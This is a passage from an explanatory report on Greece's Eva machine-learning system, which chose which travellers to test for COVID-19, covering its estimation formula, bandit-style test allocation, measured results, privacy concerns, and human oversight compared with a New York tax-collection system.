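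Eva used only part of this, in anonymised form: country and region of origin, age group and gender. Hamsa Bastani, one of the designers, told Exemplars in Global Health's *Machine learning tool slowed the spread of COVID in Greece* that lawyers and privacy experts on the team helped keep the data to a minimum. She said the team was surprised by how little information they needed. They did not ask for a traveller's occupation, for example.

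Age and gender never improved the predictions enough for Eva to use them to define separate risk groups. A second version could therefore have left both out, although the designers had to collect them first to learn this. The deletion rule probably did little harm to Eva's risk estimates, because they used only the last two weeks of test results.

In *What if AI-powered passenger locator forms could help stop the spread*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Kritikos (2020) wrote that it is unclear how travellers can give informed consent to a form they must complete to enter the country. EU law also allows governments to use personal data without consent for tasks in the public interest, but they must then justify the need for each item of data, which makes the choice of inputs more important. Kritikos also warned that the system could stigmatise people it wrongly marked as a risk, and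 called for impact assessments of such algorithms.

### How Eva learned

Eva first estimated the share of each type of traveller who were infected. It normally defined types by country, and split a country only if the results from one of its regions clearly differed from the rest.

The raw results were too erratic to use directly, because only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected and some countries sent very few people. Eva therefore combined each type's results with the average for all types:

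$$\hat r_k=\frac{S}{S+n_k}\,r_0+\frac{n_k}{S+n_k}\cdot\frac{X_k}{n_k}$$

Here $r_0$ is the average, $n_k$ is the number of recent tests on type $k$, $X_k$ is the number of positive results, and $S$ sets how much weight the average gets. Suppose $r_0$ is 0.2% and $S$ is 300. A country with one positive result in 100 tests gets an estimate of 0.4%, well below its raw rate of 1%. A country with 30 positive results in 3,000 tests has the same raw rate but gets 0.93%, because it has 30 times as many tests.

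The designers chose this simple formula partly because officials could check it. They also tried gradient boosting, a prediction method that combines many decision trees. Adding a single positive result from one country changed the method's estimates for other countries by between -81% and +504%. Officials used the estimates to decide on travel restrictions, and they could not have justified restricting travel from one country because of a single traveller from another.

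Eva then chose whom to test by ranking types of traveller on an index that combined the estimated infection rate with a bonus for uncertainty. The bonus was there because if Eva tested only travellers from the riskiest countries, it would soon have no recent results from the others and would miss a new outbreak there. This is a bandit algorithm like the one mentioned earlier, except that it chooses what to explore based on uncertainty rather than at random.

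Results took 24 to 48 hours, and Eva had to plan each day's tests in advance. Without a correction, it would have kept testing an uncertain type until the first results came back. The designers therefore made it count every pending test as if the expected result had already arrived. If the estimated rate is 0.4%, 100 pending tests count as 0.4 positive and 99.6 negative results. The estimate stays the same, but the bonus shrinks because Eva treats the estimate as based on more results.

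On 1 September, the uncorrected version would have tested over half of the arrivals from a country with an estimated 0.54 infections per 1,000 travellers, but only about 30% of those from a country with an estimated 2.89. The corrected version tested nearly all arrivals from the country with the higher rate and very few from the other.

Finally, Eva chose where to test. Suppose Athens has 50 tests left and an island airport has five. Travellers from country X land at both, while those from country Y land only on the island. If X is next in the ranking, Eva assigns the test to a traveller from X in Athens, which leaves the island's tests for travellers from Y.

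### How many more infections Eva found

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have in August and September, and 1.36 times as many in October. Random testing would have needed 85% more tests to match Eva's August and September result.

These are calculations, since Greece did not test one group of travellers at random and another with Eva. As a simplified example, suppose 2,000 travellers have an infection rate of 0.4% and 8,000 have a rate of 0.15%, so 20 people are infected. With 2,000 tests, random testing would find 4 of them on average. If the system gave 1,800 tests to the first group and 200 to the second, it would find 7.5. Travellers within each group are chosen at random, so the test results also provide the infection rates that the calculation needs.

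Random testing is a weak baseline, although Greece had originally planned to use it. Bastani and colleagues also compared Eva with rules that tested travellers in proportion to their country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. In the peak season, Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as these rules. In October, it found only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many. One likely reason is that fewer people were travelling, so tests covered a larger share of arrivals and the choice of whom to test mattered less.

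Part of the advantage came from better data. Bastani told WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022) that national statistics mostly reflected patients with symptoms, who are very different from people going on holiday. Exemplars in Global Health reports that public data typically showed a rise in infections about nine days late.

Most infected travellers still went undetected. Random tests on 16.7% of arrivals would find about 16.7% of infections, and Eva found 1.85 times as many, or about 31%. Exemplars in Global Health gives a higher figure, about 40%, and credits Eva in its title with slowing the spread of the disease in Greece. But these comparisons count infections found at the border, not how many people caught the virus inside the country.

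### Human decisions in the two systems

Both governments made their physical limits hard, and New York did the same with its legal rules. They relied on people in different ways.

In New York, the system carried out more than 30,000 automated collection actions a week and passed more than 8,000 pieces of work to staff. A team of 5 to 15 people checked the rules and the proposed allocations and oversaw the limits on hours. Between 30 and 40 call-centre agents saw a recommended action on their screens, and hundreds of others just received the cases the system sent them.

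In Greece, the system automatically chose which travellers to test each day, but officials still set the travel rules for whole countries. To help set those rules, they used a dashboard that showed the estimated risk of each type of traveller, with its margin of error. Some officials thought it wasteful to test travellers from countries that seemed safe. The designers persuaded them by pointing out that a country that seemed safe could be dangerous if its estimate had a wide margin of error.

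Officials also chose the network of laboratories, which raised the problem of weights again. With more transport routes, the system would find more infections but cost more money, and officials were unwilling or unable to say how many euros an infection was worth. The designers tried different values per infection and showed officials the resulting networks. Going from 31 routes to 43 raised the expected number of infections found only slightly, so officials could choose a network without setting a value themselves.

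This openness did not extend to travellers, and a simple formula helps with accountability only if the people it affects can see it. Chelioudakis found the official website unclear about how a person's country of residence and recent travel affected the decision to test them.

### Equity and experiments

Greece, like New York, appears to have set no limit on differences between groups. When WBUR asked about discrimination, Bastani answered that an algorithm based on actual test results could reduce bias, because people often overestimate the risk from certain groups. This is a good argument against prejudice, but it does not settle how the burden should be shared. Even if all its estimates were correct, Eva could select nearly everybody from a high-risk country for testing and few people from a safe one. The burden, a test and isolation while waiting for the result, was fairly small. A levy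 on a bank account is much more serious, so New York had more reason to measure who was affected.

The same difference explains why Greece could experiment more freely. Eva tested some low-risk travellers to gather information. Abe and colleagues describe no equivalent in New York, and a tax department could hardly justify taking money from someone's bank account as an experiment. It could more easily experiment with mild actions, such as sending a random group of debtors a letter before issuing a warrant. This would improve its data and provide the control group that its evaluation lacked.

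### After the first deployments

Eva stopped at the end of October 2020, when the tourist season ended and Greece went back into lockdown. Exemplars in Global Health notes that Eva would be of little use to a country that can test everyone or has no central database of arrivals and test results.

By June 2022, Canada and several European countries had approached the designers about using the Greek system, according to WBUR. Each would have had to adapt it to its own privacy and immigration rules. Bastani was also working on a version for Sierra Leone, to help distribute vaccines and essential medicines to community hospitals. The main limit there would be the supply of medicines. A hospital that received too few would have to turn patients away, so setting a minimum for each hospital would matter more than setting a minimum for tests did at the Greek border.
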